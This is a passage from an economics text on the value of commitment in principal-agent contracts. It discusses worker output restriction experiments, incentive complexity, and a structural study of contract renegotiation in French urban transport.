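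A principal can also judge workers as a group. In the envelope experiment, a group of seven lost the higher rate only if at least four of them completed more than 29 envelopes. Each worker could hope that the others would hold back, and first-period output was almost the same as when there was no threshold. But when workers could talk for three minutes beforehand, much of the output restriction returned, even though nobody could check who kept to an agreement. Workers in most workplaces can talk for longer, and the factory studies describe workers who could see what their colleagues produced and punish them for it. Group targets may therefore work best for people who rarely meet, such as the managers of shops in different towns.

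Moving workers to new jobs quickly may also make them hold back less. Bellemare and Shearer found that planters held back less on the short block, where they had less time to benefit from a higher rate. This fits the argument for job transfers, but the short block also had almost twice as many planters. Larger crews find it harder to cooperate, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the length of the job.

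Some firms may benefit from pay schemes that workers don't fully understand. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) report field and laboratory experiments in which complicated schemes hid some of the incentives from workers. The workers put in more effort than fully rational ones would have, which made the outcome more efficient. Bojilov and colleagues point out that the workers in the field experiment were new, while the salespeople at CCU had years to learn how their goals were set. If a firm relies on confusion, the benefit will probably shrink as its workers gain experience.

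### What would full commitment be worth?

Most of these studies measure lost output, which is a poor guide to what commitment is worth to a principal. In the two-period supplier example with δ = 1, average first-period output is 6 units with full commitment, with separation under one-period contracts, and with pooling. The principal still earns less without commitment, because the wrong agents make the units or the principal pays more for them. Similarly, a 19% rise in sales at CCU is worth less to the company if it has to pay much more commission to get it.

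*The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort, 2013) puts a value on commitment in French urban transport by estimating operators' hidden costs and calculating what would have happened under a contract that was never signed. Local authorities there hire operators under two kinds of contract. A fixed-price contract pays a set subsidy and lets the operator keep any savings, while a cost-plus contract covers whatever the operator spends. Efficient operators gain more from a fixed price, so an operator's choice of contract reveals something about its costs.

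Gagnepain and his co-authors found that subsidies were higher after a cost-plus contract than after a fixed-price one. Renegotiation can explain this. An operator that chooses cost-plus reveals that it is probably inefficient, and the authority can then offer it a more generous fixed price to encourage it to cut costs. Efficient operators that expect this offer have less reason to accept a fixed price at the start.

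Gagnepain and his co-authors estimated the costs and preferences that would lead authorities and operators in a model with renegotiation to behave as the real ones had. Holding these estimates fixed, they recalculated the contracts for authorities that could commit fully. They concluded that better commitment would bring significant welfare gains, most of which would go to the operators.

In the supplier example, the principal gains from commitment and the efficient agent loses. The French model allows only two forms of contract and a wider range of costs, so the gains from commitment can go to different parties. Its estimate also depends on renegotiation being the reason for the higher subsidies. If authorities raised subsidies because of political pressure or growing demand for transport, the estimated cost of weak commitment would include some of that increase. No French authority in the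 data had full commitment, so nobody can check the calculated outcome against a real one.
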